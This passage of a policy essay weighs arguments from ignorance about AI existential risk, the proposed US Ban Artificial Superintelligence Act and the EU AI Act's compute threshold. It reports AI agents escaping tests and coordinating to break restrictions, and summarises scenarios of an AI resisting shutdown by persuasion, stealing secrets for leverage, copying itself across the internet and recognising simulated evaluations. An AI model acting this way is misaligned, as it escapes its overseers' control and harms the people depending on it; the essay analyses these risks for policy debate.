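Fearon's question also raises a practical problem that the reply does not resolve. People who cannot conceive of a danger cannot tell which precautions would reduce it. Cities used quarantine against plague long before anyone knew what caused it, but they had seen the disease arrive with travellers and ships. Without that experience, they might have quarantined the wrong people or burned the wrong goods. The example above assumes this kind of knowledge when it supposes that the risk can be halved. A person who knew nothing about machine minds could not say whether a year of safety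 research would halve the risk or leave it unchanged.

Superintelligence is probably not inconceivable in this way, though. Bostrom's definition describes what it could do, and people already deal with chess programs that play better than they can understand. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's own argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons from an AI-assisted first strike, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. To argue this, he must be able to conceive of a superintelligence well enough to judge its limits.

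Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Yet they also describe in some detail how a superintelligence might gain power. The two positions are compatible if people can foresee some of its methods but not all of them, in which case there would be more dangers than the ones they list.

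### Whether the argument proves too much

If ignorance were enough to make a technology an existential issue, many technologies would qualify. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, so someone could use the same reasoning as the argument about AI to claim that people should treat the breeding of a new apple as a threat to humanity, because nobody can predict what form a new organism will take or how it will affect people, and a harmful one could do irreversible damage. This reasoning fails because people know a great deal about apples even without an agreed definition of life.

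According to Forkast, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has similarly warned policymakers against treating each new technology as if they had never faced anything like it. The advice is sensible in general, but it doesn't settle whether AI is one of the exceptions.

Unknown benefits count as well, since a person who knows nothing about either the benefits or the dangers has no obvious reason to count only the dangers. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) opposes a ban on superintelligence partly because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. If building AI has the same probability p of an unforeseen benefit worth 1,000 as of a catastrophe worth −1,000, and is otherwise worth 10, the two extremes cancel out. The expected value of building is then 10 − 20p, which is still +4 when p is 30%.

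A defender can answer that the possible harm and the possible benefits are not symmetrical, because people who miss the benefits this decade may still get them in the next, whereas extinction is permanent. This is a good reason for a delay, but it doesn't justify giving up the benefits forever, and a delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured. Counting extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help the defender, because any probability above zero would then be enough to forbid not only AI but also harmless things like the apple.

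The more convincing reply is that AI, unlike an apple, has a specific route to power over people. Armstrong lists properties that no earlier technology combined: an AI might copy itself, think faster than people, improve its own algorithms, and work directly with the computers people depend on. Rendall and colleagues write that it could use these abilities to spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people not to switch it off, or steal secrets to bargain with. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world.

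AI agents have already escaped from tests and planted malware, so some of this is no longer speculation. But access to computers does not by itself give AI a way to cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a combination of properties makes AI worth special attention, then break the path to an existential outcome into separate transitions. A hazardous process has to have serious effects in the real world, those effects have to spread widely, and attempts to stop them have to fail. The result has to be a catastrophe for civilization as a whole, and people then have to fail to survive or recover from it. Evidence for one transition is not evidence for all the others. For example, even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors, because people live in many places and circumstances.

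Their diagram of this path has six arrows. If each transition had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have a probability of about 1.6%. At 30% each it would be about 0.07%, and at 80% each about 26%. In the made-up example, these figures fall on both sides of the break-even point, so people who disagree only moderately about each step can reach opposite decisions. (Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and the calculation leaves out other paths, such as people gradually handing over authority until they can't take it back.)

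This reply defends step 5 by adding information about what AI systems can do. Someone who uses it can explain why AI deserves more attention than apples, but can no longer say that AI is dangerous because we know nothing about it.

### Defining superintelligence in law

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493. Sanders argued for it partly from what is unknown, saying that the heads of AI companies admit they "do not fully understand the technology". His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also cites evidence, including that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover this.

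Supporters of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence use two arguments that people in this dispute tend to mix. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who argues from uncertainty, saying superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer who instead thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

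Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two ways for a system to count as superintelligent:

- It shows capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or people could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

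The word "match" makes the first test much broader than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. He requires a system to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, but one that merely equals them in many domains would meet the first test. Chen and colleagues, who think leading language models already have human-level intelligence, would presumably have to conclude that superintelligence has arrived. Cappelletti's report on the bill describes the threshold as exceeding human ability, which would cover fewer systems. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604 of July 2025, used nearly the same test to define artificial general intelligence. According to BillTrack50, the definition was AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

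The second test doesn't require defining intelligence, because it is based directly on the danger. But regulators would struggle to apply it, because they could test for the dangerous ability only in simulations, which a capable system might recognize.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits listed. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors' announcement describes today's models as able to do both, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already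 built.

That seems right about hacking, but whether current systems automate AI research depends on what has to be automatic. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against reading too much into such figures. Handing a task to a machine is different from automating the whole research process, and neither guarantees faster progress. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether 26% of the work counts as automation.

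Supporters might reply that they want to cover today's systems, since these are the ones that have escaped from tests. That position is consistent, but they would need to defend it as a proposal to ban current AI. Vague wording is also a serious problem because people could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that recklessness would be enough for a criminal violation.

The European Union uses a number instead. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not define superintelligence. As adopted in 2024, Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can estimate this before they start training, using a common rule of thumb:

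training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. Doubling the tokens to 20 trillion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it.

Doubling a model's training text does not suddenly make it dangerous, so the computing threshold is only a proxy for danger, and it will probably become a worse one. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^23 in five years, far below the threshold. Narayanan thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people would be a more important and more workable target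 for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence.

The Act allows for some of these errors. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Under Article 55, the developer of a designated model has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. If the presumption is wrong, the developer has done some unnecessary testing. Under the American bill, a useful system could be shut down and its makers sent to prison because of a similar mistake, so the bill's definitions would have to be much more accurate than a count of operations.
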